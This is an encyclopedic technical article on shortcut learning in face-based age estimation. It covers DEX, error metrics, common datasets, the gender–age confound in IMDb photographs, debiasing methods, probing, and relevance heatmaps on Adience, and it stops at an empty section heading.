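# Shortcut learning in face-based age estimation

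## What a face-age model learns and what counts as a shortcut

A face-based age estimator is software that takes a photograph of a person's face and estimates their age, either in years or as an age group such as 25 to 32. In *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016) foresaw its use in vending machines that refuse alcohol to minors, advertising boards that adapt to the passer-by and police searches of video footage. Online platforms now also use estimators to enforce minimum ages, commonly 13, and *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a growing reliance on them for this purpose.

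Current estimators are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the outputs come close to the known ages in a large set of photographs. Nobody gives the network a description of ageing, so it can learn to use anything in the pictures that varies with age, such as wrinkles, but also a beard, a studio backdrop or the look of an old print. When age and some other property vary together in a collection, so that a model can use either one to fit the labels, the data are confounded. A model that has fitted the other property will look competent until it is tested on photographs in which the two no longer vary together.

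### From a photograph to an age

Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, describe a framework that most of the field shares: collect data, prepare the images, design the model, then train and evaluate it. DEX (Deep EXpectation), built by Rothe and colleagues, is a convenient example of these steps. It is old, but it won a 2015 competition with 115 registered teams, and newer systems still follow its general plan.

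DEX first runs a face detector on copies of the photograph rotated in steps of five degrees, since heads and cameras may be tilted. It keeps the detection with the highest score and turns that face upright. It then widens the detected box by 40% of the face's width and height on every side, crops the photograph to that box and resizes the crop to 256 by 256 pixels. The crop goes into VGG-16, a convolutional network (one that passes small filters across an image, layer upon layer) already trained to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 object categories. Rothe and colleagues gave it a new last layer with 101 outputs, one for each age from 0 to 100. They trained it further on celebrity photographs from the web, and finally on the training part of whichever dataset they wanted to test on.

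The 101 outputs are probabilities that add up to one. DEX returns their weighted average,

E = Σ yᵢ · oᵢ,

where yᵢ is an age and oᵢ the probability that the network gives it. A network that puts 50% on age 30, 30% on 32 and 20% on 40 returns 32.6. One could have the network return a single number directly, but Rothe and colleagues found such training unstable, because a few very wrong predictions produce very large corrections. On the competition's validation photographs the direct version missed by 3.65 years on average and the weighted average by 3.25. Sarridis and colleagues still use the same kind of average, a decade later, to turn probabilities over age groups into one age.

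Much of the research after DEX went into new loss functions, the formulas for error that training lowers. These seem to have mattered less than their inventors believed. Paplhám and Franc held the rest of the system fixed and found that, with enough pre-training, no specialised loss did significantly better than the standard classification loss. Image resolution, network type and above all the amount of pre-training data affected the error more.

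The crop determines what information a network can use to estimate age. A 40% margin around the face includes hair, neck, some clothing and a strip of background. Rothe and colleagues kept this margin because it improved accuracy. Paplhám and Franc later compared three crops: one showing little more than the eyes and mouth, one from chin to forehead, and one with the whole head. The whole-head crop had the lowest error, or tied for it, on four of six datasets, and its advantage over the tightest crop ranged from a few hundredths of a year to more than half a year. Hair and the outline of the head contain information about age, and the background may too, but average errors don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

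Rothe and colleagues tested which parts of the image DEX used by blanking out one strip at a time, each a tenth of the image's width or height, and recording how much the error grew. Covering the eyes increased the error most, followed by covering the upper lip and the bottom of the nose, and the strips that mattered most all lay within the face. This suggests that DEX did not rely mainly on the background, at least for the competition's photographs. The test is less informative about which features of the eye region the network used, because crow's feet and reading glasses fall in the same strip.

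### Years of error, two kinds of age, and thresholds

The standard score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which predictions miss, ignoring direction:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |predicted age − true age|.

Errors of +2, −3 and +7 years give a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4 years. MAE ignores the direction of errors, so an estimator that overestimates every teenager's age by three years has the same MAE as one that underestimates it by three years. This is a serious flaw if the purpose is to keep children out of something. For datasets with age groups instead of exact ages, researchers report the share of faces placed in the right group, and often a "1-off" accuracy that also accepts an adjacent group. On a dataset of phone photographs with eight age groups, DEX placed 64.0% of faces in the right group and 96.6% within one group of it.

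A model's mean absolute error (MAE) depends on the photographs used to test it. A same-source test uses held-out images from the collection the model trained on, while a cross-dataset test uses images from a collection not used in training. After training on some of the police mugshots in the MORPH dataset, DEX had an MAE of 2.68 years on other mugshots from the same dataset, compared with 6.30 for human workers. However, the images were split at random, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. In *AgeDB*, Moschoglou, Papaioannou and colleagues (2017) then tested the published DEX network, without further training, on their new collection of photographs of famous people, where its MAE was 13.1 years.

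The people who build these systems know part of the reason for such gaps. Rothe and colleagues write that the last round of training lets the network pick up "the particularities, the distribution, and the bias of each dataset", and they count this as an advantage because it lowers the error on that dataset. But they also showed that a version of DEX fitted to MORPH, whose subjects cluster around two ages, gave predictions with two clusters on the competition's photographs, which have no such pattern.

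What the labels measure also varies. Real age is the number of years since birth. Apparent age is the age that human viewers guess from the picture, and the 2015 competition used it, averaging the guesses of at least ten people per photograph. Its organisers scored each prediction x with

ε = 1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ is the average guess and σ the spread of the guesses. A prediction that is five years off costs 0.39 if the viewers' guesses had a spread of five years, and 0.96 if the spread was only two. DEX won with an average of 0.265, against a human reference of 0.34.

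Apparent age is close enough to real age that it can replace it as the training label. Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, trained a network on real ages and then on apparent ages, and tested both versions against real age. Training on apparent ages gave the lower mean absolute error, 9.2 years against 10.4. They attribute this to people who look much older or younger than they are, who act as noise in the real-age labels. When they also gave the network each person's gender, race, makeup and degree of smiling, the error fell a little further for both apparent and real age.

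Many uses need no age at all, only a yes or no. For an estimator f and a minimum age τ, Sarridis and colleagues write the decision as

h(x) = 1 if f(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

with τ = 13 in their experiments. A twelve-year-old whom the estimator puts at 13.2 gets through on an error of 1.2 years. A fifty-year-old whom it puts at 38 also gets through, and the twelve-year error has no consequences. Near the threshold, small errors and their direction decide everything, so a respectable MAE over all ages is weak evidence that the gate works.

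### Shortcuts

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to group failures from across machine learning. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but doesn't carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

Their simplest case is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had been going by position. It could also have sorted the training pictures by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars, or by shape, as a person would. All three rules fit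 the training pictures equally well.

A shortcut differs from overfitting in that a model using one can still do well on held-out images from the same source. An overfitted model does badly on that test because it has fitted accidents of its training images. To find a shortcut, somebody has to change the conditions, and has to guess beforehand which condition to change. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network's design would have kept it from taking the position shortcut, so the type of model matters as well as the data. A larger dataset does not help much if the new images have the same bias. The case in their article that most resembles age estimation is a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays. It worked well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and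 some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on the intended rule, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". Everyone agrees on the rule for telling stars from moons, but the rule for estimating age from a face needs more argument. It helps to sort the features of a photograph that can correlate with age.

A face-age model is meant to rely on facial ageing, which means the changing proportions of a child's face and, later, the lines and folds of the skin. Anything else that correlates with age in the data is an incidental cue, and there are three kinds. Grey hair, beards, makeup and glasses are changeable signs of age, which age influences but people can easily alter. Background, camera and date are collection cues, which correlate with age only because of how the photographs were gathered. In FG-NET, an early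 dataset that follows 82 people over the years, most pictures are scans of paper prints and only the recent ones were taken digitally, so a digital look suggests that the subject was near the oldest age at which they appear in the dataset. The third kind is the person's identity. A network that has learned to associate a particular face with an age of about 45 can predict 45 for the next picture of that person, whatever the skin looks like. If a dataset holds many pictures of each person, as with mugshots from repeat arrests, a carelessly designed test will count this as successful age estimation.

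Hardly anyone would defend a collection cue, but people disagree about changeable signs, and grey hair is the hardest case. Ageing turns hair grey, so an estimator that ignored it would lose good evidence that any human judge would use, and would be less accurate on most faces. But Sarridis and colleagues point out that a cue can have a causal tie to age and still be unsafe to rely on. Their example is facial hair, which is strong evidence of adulthood but can be drawn on by a child. They classify hair colour and makeup differently, as spurious attributes, which predict the label in the training data without any causal tie to it. That is right for the case they discuss, blond hair as a cue to gender, but it does not fit grey hair as a cue to age.

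Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends largely on what the estimator is for. Grey hair is an acceptable cue for estimating the average age of a crowd at a station, since few people dyed their hair to mislead the camera and a modest error in either direction does no harm. At an age gate, the person in the picture gains from being misjudged and can use any cue they control to fool the model. An estimator of apparent age should take into account makeup that leads viewers to guess higher, but if the target is real age, the same makeup causes errors, mainly for the people who wear it.

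Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on how heavily the model relies on it. An estimator that adds three years for grey hair and bases the rest of its prediction on the face is using the evidence sensibly. But one that predicts 60 for anyone with white hair is using a shortcut, and it will fail on a person whose hair turned white at 30. The two estimators may have a similar mean absolute error (MAE) on ordinary photographs. Telling them apart requires a paired edit, which changes one cue in a photograph, keeps the rest the same, and compares the predictions for the two versions.

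### Why the best rule can be the wrong one

A model can learn shortcuts even with a better training procedure, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model must decide whether a person is under 40, and the two age groups are equally common. It can use two cues in each photograph: the face, which indicates the correct group 85% of the time, and the background, which does so 95% of the time. Within each group, whether one cue is right is independent of whether the other is.

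The weight of a cue that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For the face this is ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, and for the background it is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Since the cues are independent given the answer, their weights add when they agree and subtract when they conflict. When both point to "under 40", the total is about 4.7, a probability of 99%. When they conflict, the background's answer is favored by 1.21, a probability of 77%. The most accurate possible rule for this data therefore always gives the background's answer, and the face changes only the model's confidence. The rule's accuracy is 95%, the same as using the background alone.

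On photographs whose background is unrelated to age, the same model still gives the answer the background suggests, so it is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. It is also overconfident. On the half of the photographs where the background and the face agree, it reports 99% confidence but is right 85% of the time. On the other half, it reports 77% confidence but is right 15% of the time. A model that used only the face would be right 85% of the time both on these photographs and on photographs from the training source. A test on photographs from the training source would still favor the model that relies on the background, by 95% to 85%.

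Adding training photographs whose backgrounds have no link with age could fix the shortcut, because the background then becomes less reliable overall. Once these photographs make up more than about 22% of the total, the background is right less than 85% of the time and the best rule is to use the face instead. This assumes that the model cannot distinguish the added photographs from the old ones. If it can, the best rule is still to use the background for the old ones.

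Real photographs contain far more than two cues, the cues are seldom independent, and no network learns the best possible rule. The example shows which way the training data pull an estimator, and that perfect training would not remove this pull. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly it affects real estimators.

### The photographs

Nine datasets recur in those experiments, and they differ considerably in whose faces they include and how reliable their age labels are.

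| Dataset | Who is pictured | Where the photographs came from | Age label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI | Actors and people with Wikipedia pages; 523,051 images | IMDb and Wikipedia | Year of the photograph minus date of birth |
| Adience | 2,284 people in private albums; 26,580 images | About 200 public Flickr albums, uploaded automatically from phones | One of eight age groups, judged by hand |
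| MORPH | About 13,600 people under arrest; 55,134 images | Police mugshots, 2003 to 2007 | Date of arrest minus date of birth |
| FG-NET | 82 people, from birth to 69; 1,002 images | Mostly scans from personal collections | Age in years, recorded for each picture |
| AgeDB | 568 famous people; 16,488 images | Google Images, searched by hand | Worked out from a caption that dates the picture |
| CACD2000 | 2,000 celebrities; 163,446 images | Search engines, by name and year, 2004 to 2013 | Year in the search minus date of birth |
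| UTKFace | People aged 0 to 116; about 24,000 images | Uncontrolled photographs, one face in each | Age in years |
| FairFace | People chosen for a balance of races; 108,501 images | Mostly Flickr | One of nine age groups |
| APPA-REAL | Mostly one person per picture; almost 8,000 images | Photographs of mixed quality and framing | Real age, and the age that viewers guessed |

Even MORPH, which looks like the most reliable of these datasets because every label comes from a police record, has inconsistent birth dates. *MORPH-II* (Bingham, Yip and colleagues, 2017) found more than one date of birth for 1,779 of the 13,617 people in the academic version, with dates up to 32 years apart. According to the local police, most of the information was self-reported. The images are also unbalanced, with about 85% showing men and 77% showing Black people.

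Moschoglou and colleagues class FG-NET's images as taken under controlled conditions, but Panis and Lanitis (2015), in *An Overview of Research Activities in Facial Age Estimation*, describe family pictures whose quality depended on the photographer, the camera and the condition of the paper, some with hats or spectacles partly covering the face. The second account is more detailed and more plausible.

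Adience's labels lie somewhere between real and apparent age. Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner, in *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces*, had no birth dates, so their labellers estimated age from the image, its tags, any accompanying text and other pictures in the same album. AgeDB was meant to improve on this by accepting only pictures with an exact date in the caption, but finding them is slow work, which limited its size.

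IMDB-WIKI instead took everything a crawler could find. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool write on its download page that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of the ages. Their method assumes that a picture with one face shows the celebrity on whose profile it appears, and that the year attached to it is right. Many of the pictures are film stills, and a film can take years to come out, so the year may be wrong.

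## Gender standing in for age in celebrity photographs

Besides having unreliable dates, IMDB-WIKI contains IMDb photographs in which the women tend to be younger than the men. This pattern reflects the film business rather than ageing, but it makes gender a collection cue, so a network can fit part of the age labels just by recognising gender. The effect can be tested unusually cleanly because every photograph has a gender label. Researchers can rearrange the collection so that age and gender are unrelated, or related the opposite way, and see what happens to the predictions. In a planted-confound test, they deliberately build the link into the training data, so they know exactly what it is when they break it.

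### Women guessed too young, men too old

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, started from the link between gender and age already in the IMDb photographs, but first had to clean the labels. They drew 150,000 photographs, balanced across individuals, and removed those whose listed gender disagreed with the estimate of Microsoft's Azure Face service or whose listed age was more than ten years away from Azure's. That left 60,000. A gender classifier trained before the cleaning scored 75% on held-out pictures, and one trained afterwards scored 99%, which suggests that many profiles had shown the wrong person.

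Their age network was VGG-M, a smaller relative of the network in DEX. It had already been trained to recognise individual faces, so they kept its lower, convolutional layers fixed and trained only the upper ones. It predicted one of twelve age groups, most five years wide, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell in the right group or one next to it. They set aside test photographs with equal numbers of men and women in every age group.

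On that test men and women have the same true ages, so their predicted ages should follow the same distribution too. They did not. The network tended to put women too low and men too high, which is the pattern of the training photographs. Alvi and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of predictions for each gender that fall at age a. It is zero when the two distributions match, and for this network it was 0.049. The number is hard to picture. If the predictions formed two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, a divergence of 0.049 would put the average man about 4.7 years above the average woman. Real predictions don't form neat bell curves and the 15 years is a guess, so this is only a rough conversion, but it suggests a gap of years rather than months.

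### Unlearning gender

Their remedy, joint learning and unlearning, adds a second classifier to the network. One classifier predicts age group and the other predicts gender, both from the same features, the 4,096 numbers that the upper layers compute for each photograph. Training alternates between two steps.

1. Hold the features still and train the gender classifier until it stops improving. It is now about as good a detector of gender as these features allow.
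2. Hold the gender classifier still and change the features, so that the age predictions improve and the gender classifier's output moves towards 50–50.

The second step uses a confusion loss, which for two genders is

L_conf = −½ (ln p_woman + ln p_man).

The confusion loss, L_conf, is about 2.31 when the gender classifier gives 99% to one gender, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 at 50–50. The features are updated to lower L_age + α · L_conf, with α set to 0.1, so accuracy on age still counts for much more than confusion about gender. This step has to alternate with updates to the gender classifier because the two have opposite objectives. If the classifier were not updated, it could fail to predict gender from the features even though a newly trained classifier could still do so easily.

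After unlearning, the divergence fell from 0.049 to 0.027. By the rough conversion above, the gap shrank from about 4.7 years to about 3.5, so roughly three quarters of it remained. Accuracy must be checked as well, since an estimator that predicted an age of 35 for everybody would have a divergence of zero. On the balanced test, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. It fell slightly more for women (78.4% to 77.4%) than for men (79.4% to 78.9%), so the estimator's predictions for men and women became more alike but remained more accurate for men.

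### Training on one link and testing on its reverse

Age and gender are naturally linked in IMDb photographs, but the link is fairly weak. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) made it total in *Learning Not to Learn* by building two training sets from photographs they had cleaned themselves. The young-women set held 36,004 photographs of women under 30 and men of 40 or more, and the young-men set held 16,800 photographs of men under 30 and women of 40 or more. A network trained on one set can be tested on the other, where the link is reversed. They also kept a test set of 13,129 photographs from the same two age ranges, with both genders in each.

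An ordinary ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) trained on the young-women set scored 77.2% for age on the ordinary test and 54.3% on the reversed set. Trained on the young-men set, it scored 62.0% and 48.9%.

A network that used only gender would score zero on the reversed set, since it would put every woman of 50 under 30. This network got 54% right, so it also learned a good deal about ageing faces. Judging by the sizes of the two sets, about 68% of the ordinary test photographs follow the young-women pattern, which raises the network's score on that test. If that estimate is right, the network was correct on about 88% of the photographs that fit its training pattern and on 54% of those that break it.

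There is an innocent explanation for some of this drop. The network trained on the young-women set had never seen a young man or an older woman, and it may simply have done badly on unfamiliar kinds of face. Kim and colleagues' repair is evidence against that as the whole story, because it added no photographs at all. They penalised the mutual information between the features and gender,

I(gender; features) = H(gender) − H(gender | features).

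H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of men and women, the uncertainty about gender is one bit before the features are known. If the features allow a guess with 99% confidence, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so the features hold about 0.92 bits of information about gender. The penalty pushes this information towards zero.

Nobody can compute the quantity exactly, so Kim and colleagues approximated it with an extra network that predicts gender from the features. Training then adjusts the features to make this network's predictions less certain. The method also uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the correction that would have helped the gender predictor before applying it to the features, so that each update makes gender harder to predict from them.

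With the penalty, accuracy on the reversed set rose from 54.3% to 65.3%, while accuracy on photographs that fit the training pattern fell from an estimated 88% to about 83%, by the same method as before. The gap between fitting and conflicting photographs shrank by almost half, from 34 points to 18, but accuracy on the ordinary test rose only from 77.2% to 77.4%. Kim and colleagues also re-implemented Alvi's method, which did slightly better than their own on the reversed set (66.8%) and worse on the ordinary test (75.1%).

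### Pushing feature vectors apart

Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, dispensed with the extra gender network. They treat the features of each photograph as an arrow and scale every arrow to the same length. Two arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Training then minimises the usual age loss plus

R = α · R⊥ + β · R∥.

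R⊥ is the average absolute similarity between the feature vectors of photographs with the same gender label, so lowering it pushes those vectors apart. R∥ falls as the vectors for photographs of the same age group but different genders become more alike, so lowering it pulls them together. The aim is for the network to treat a man and a woman of 45 as similar, but not to treat two women as similar just because they are women.

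In the IMDb experiment, the pulling term had no pairs of men and women from the same age group to act on, because no age group in either the young-women or the young-men set contains both. Tartaglione and colleagues note in general terms that the pulling term needs such pairs. In their tests on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, pulling helped more than pushing. Accuracy rose from 33.4% to 45.7% with pushing only, to 75.4% with pulling only, and to 83.7% with both. Even so, their method had the best reversed-set score so far on the faces, 76.0% after training on the young-women set.

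Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, then removed the need for gender labels. They first train an ordinary network, expecting it to learn the easy cue. They cluster its features with a standard algorithm and use the cluster numbers in place of gender labels for a second round of training with EnD. Accuracy on the reversed set rose again, to 80.4%. They suggest that noise in the supplied labels limited the earlier version's accuracy. Another possible reason is that the clusters may not match gender exactly. Some age groups would then span two clusters, and the pulling term would have pairs again.

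| Method | Trained on young women and older men: reversed set | Same training: ordinary test | Trained on young men and older women: reversed set | Same training: ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.3% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| Alvi and colleagues' unlearning | 66.8% | 75.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' penalty | 65.3% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| EnD | 76.0% | 80.2% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
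| EnD with clusters | 80.4% | 83.4% | 70.8% | 76.1% |

For the last two rows, Barbano and colleagues explain that they chose α and β by testing candidate values on a quarter of the reversed set, scored the result on the other three quarters, and then rotated the quarters. This gave their method an advantage, but tuning only two numbers can hardly account for a gain of more than 20 points by itself. The tuning also requires photographs in which the link is reversed, and a developer who already has those could just add them to the training set. The figures for the first three rows come from Kim and colleagues' paper, and the two teams may not have tuned with equal care.

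Newer work adds little to the age results. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, from the same year as EnD, used the same IMDb sets but reported results only for gender, with age as the bias to remove. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source toolkit for comparing debiasing methods, includes a version of UTKFace in which age or race goes with gender 90% of the time, but there too the network predicts gender. *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (2024) also treats age as the attribute to ignore. In its UTKFace tests, Kim's method and EnD both did poorly on fairness measures while some other older methods improved on an ordinary network, so a method that works on one set of photographs may not work on another.

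### Information present and information used

Alvi and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's finished features to find out what information those features contain. A probe recovered gender with 99% accuracy from the features of the ordinary age network. This shows that the features contain information about gender, but it doesn't prove that the network uses gender to estimate age.

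Recovering gender from the age network with 99% accuracy does not prove that the network uses gender to estimate age. The researchers also trained one network to recognise which way a head is turned and another to recognise ancestral origin, and probes recovered gender from both with the same accuracy, although gender is not a plausible cue to head direction. All these networks began as the same face-recognition network and shared the same fixed lower layers. Gender helps to tell people apart, so the features probably encoded it before any training on age.

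Suppose two estimators compute identical features, one of which signals gender. Estimator A's final step gives that feature no weight, while estimator B's subtracts six years from the predicted age when the feature signals a woman. Only B has the shortcut, but a probe that predicts gender scores 99% on both because it uses only the features, not the final step.

Language model researchers have met the same problem. In controlled tests with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could recover a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require that property. Some of the accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control for this from Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word type a random label and checked how well the same probe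 could learn those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its high score on the real property reflects the probe more than the network.

The same 2026 paper describes the alternative, which is to remove the gender information and check whether the output changes. In iterative nullspace projection, a researcher trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the features, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than chance. If the predicted ages then change, something in the deleted directions was contributing to them.

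If a network stays accurate after information about a property is removed, it did not need that property. A fall in accuracy doesn't show that it did, because, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* warns, the removal may have deleted something else as well. Most of Alvi's results are of the first kind. With little information about gender left, the network lost less than a point of accuracy, so it could do almost as well without it. This doesn't show whether the original network used gender. The evidence that it did comes from its predictions on the balanced test and, more strongly, from its fall in accuracy on the reversed sets.

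A model's features can contain demographic information that the model does not use. On chest X-rays, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found small performance gaps between demographic groups in a model, even though a probe could easily recover demographic information from its features. It also found that nonlinear probes picked up demographic information that linear ones had missed, so a low probe score does not prove that the information is absent. Kim and colleagues' gender predictor was a single layer and therefore a weak detector, so features that defeat it may still contain information about gender. Among models that estimate age from biological samples, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise found that the probes' accuracy on sex and other attributes fell as the pressure to remove them rose,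 but stayed above chance.

### Ages checked by other age models

Both IMDb studies relied on existing age estimators to decide which labels to trust. Alvi and colleagues used Azure, while Kim and colleagues used networks trained on the Adience photographs and kept 112,340 of 460,723 faces. If those estimators tend to guess women too young, the cleaning carries that error into the remaining data.

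As an invented example, suppose that a model used to clean the data has errors with a standard deviation of six years, and that on average it estimates men's ages correctly but women's five years too young. A rule that discards any photograph whose label is more than ten years from the model's estimate would then remove about 21% of correctly labelled women and 10% of correctly labelled men. If the model's error is worse for older women, the rule removes them at the highest rate, and age and gender are more strongly linked in the cleaned photographs than in the originals. The remaining faces are also easier to estimate, so every accuracy figure is too high. The test can't reveal these problems because the test photographs went through the same filter.

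This matters more for small effects than for large ones. It could plausibly distort a change in divergence from 0.049 to 0.027, or a loss of 0.8 points in accuracy. It is a poor explanation for the results on the reversed sets, where the ordinary network's accuracy fell by more than 30 points whichever way gender and age were linked in training. An error that always made women look younger would not hurt both networks in much the same way. The researchers also had little choice, given how many pictures showed the wrong person.

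*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used birth dates from Wikidata to calculate the ages of people in a sample of IMDB-WIKI, then dropped every picture in which no actor's age fell within five years of the range predicted by a FairFace model. Its main finding is that crowdworkers, who picked the older of two faces in 250,249 comparisons, systematically saw women as younger than men of the same age. If women in these pictures really do show fewer signs of their age, a network trained on perfectly balanced photographs might also judge them to be younger. Some of the bias on Alvi's balanced test may therefore come from how celebrities look and not from a shortcut.

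Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic avoided the cleaning problem in *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (2020) by building a dataset by hand. They collected 41,036 images of 1,045 public figures from videos with known dates, calculated each age from the date of birth, and put no person in both the training and test sets. Their estimator was less accurate for women, and the difference widened with age. Among people over 60, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 11.4 years for women and 8.9 for men. So the worse results for women do not depend on labels filtered by another model.

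### Where gender and ageing overlap

Georgopoulos and colleagues then tried to remove gender from their estimator's features by splitting them into an age part and a gender part and forcing the two to be independent. This did not close the gap. They blame makeup and plastic surgery, arguing that women put more varied effort into looking young and that celebrities do so more than most. If they are right, the problem is in the faces themselves, because makeup over a wrinkle hides evidence of age whether or not the features encode gender.

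A larger error for women differs from a gender shortcut, although both can lead to unfair results. Puc, Štruc and Grm, in *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, tested ready-made estimators and found average errors of 7.0 years for men and 7.9 for women on the APPA-REAL photographs, but almost no difference on UTKFace. They argue that the gender balance of the training photographs cannot explain this, since the estimator trained on nearly balanced data also did worse on women. The gap persists in recent systems, with *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reporting average errors of 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women. Testing for the shortcut would require knowing whether the estimates for women were too low or too high, which these averages do not show.

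Kim and colleagues note that age and gender "are not completely independent features", and they think this is why their gains on faces were smaller than on coloured digits, where a network can discard colour without losing information about shape. Sarridis and colleagues point out that hair, cosmetics, skin texture and facial hair tend to occur together with both age and gender presentation in natural photographs. A beard indicates both a man and an adult, so a method that removes every trace of gender has to remove some evidence of age. Alvi and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed gender, ancestral origin and head pose together. Age accuracy dropped from 79% to 74%, while the networks for their other three tasks lost no accuracy after the same treatment.

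Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues put a limit on what removal can achieve. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) proves that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A),

where Z is the features, Y the thing to predict (here age) and A the attribute to remove (here gender). In words, the features can hold no more information about age than the information they still hold about gender, plus whatever uncertainty about age remains once the gender is known.

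In the young-women training set, the women are all under 30 and the men are all over 40, so the second term covers only differences within each gender, such as whether a man is 45 or 65. Features with no information about gender could not separate young from old in these photographs. Accuracy on the reversed set still rose because the method fell short of its stated goal of removing gender information. A penalty of moderate strength can weaken the most obvious signs of gender while preserving wrinkles and face shape, which also reveal gender in this training set.

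Debiasing can also fail outright. Li and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs after removing all blond men and all women with other hair colours. On a balanced test the ordinary network scored 66.1%, Kim's method 64.8% and EnD 66.5%, and none of the six debiasing methods they tried removed much of the information about gender. In those training photographs, gender alone was enough to predict whether someone was blond. The age networks, by contrast, had to learn something about ageing itself to tell a man of 45 from a man of 65, and part of that probably carried over to the women.

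## Background and clothing in the Adience photographs

Unlike gender in the IMDb photographs, background and clothing are not labelled, so researchers cannot simply reverse their correlation with age. To find out whether an age estimator relies on them, researchers have mostly used heatmaps that show which pixels contributed to a prediction. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to Adience, whose photographs come from private albums and show people in uncontrolled clothing and surroundings.

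They trained four convolutional networks to place each face in one of Adience's eight age groups. AdienceNet and CaffeNet are fairly small, while GoogleNet and VGG-16 are deeper. Some started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects. One version of VGG-16 started from ImageNet weights that Rothe and colleagues had trained further on IMDB-WIKI's celebrity faces.

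### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score that the network gives to an age group and passes that score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel holds a share of it. Each neuron divides what it holds among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and z_j is the total of all contributions to j. The relevance of a neuron that feeds several others is the sum of the shares it gets from them. Under the conservation rule, total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the score.

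Suppose the output for "60 and over" depends on two neurons. Neuron A has an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 3, so it contributes 6. Neuron B has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5, so it contributes −2, and the score is 4. LRP gives A a relevance of (6/4) · 4 = 6 and B a relevance of (−2/4) · 4 = −2, which also add up to 4. If 1.5 of A's activation came from a drooping eyelid and 0.5 from a curtain, the eyelid would receive 4.5 of A's 6 units of relevance and the curtain 1.5. On the heatmap, the eyelid would be strongly red, the curtain faintly red, and the parts of the image that activated neuron B blue.

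Lapuschkin and colleagues used this rule, with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, only in the last layers. In the convolutional layers they used a version that handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i←j) = (2 · z⁺_ij / Σz⁺ − z⁻_ij / Σz⁻) · R_j.

This rule gives 8 and −4 for the same two neurons. The total is still 4, but the evidence against the age group has doubled and the curtain's share has risen from 1.5 to 2. Conservation therefore does not determine how much credit each pixel gets, and the strength of a colour depends partly on the rule. Conservation also does not guarantee that removing the curtain would lower the score by the curtain's share. The drop does equal the share under the simple rule in an example this small, but a deep network has many neurons that switch off below a threshold, so the two can differ.

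Covering the parts of a face that a heatmap highlights tests whether the network relies on them. Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, using networks that score how happy a face looks. As the heatmaps had suggested, covering the mouth with skin colour lowered the score significantly and covering the eyes did not. In their heatmaps for age, sagging eyelids were the strongest sign of an old face and grey hair was a sign only sometimes. They did not repeat the covering test for age, and their photographs showed an oval face on a white frame, so the heatmaps could not show whether a network relies on background.

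### Two versions of the same network

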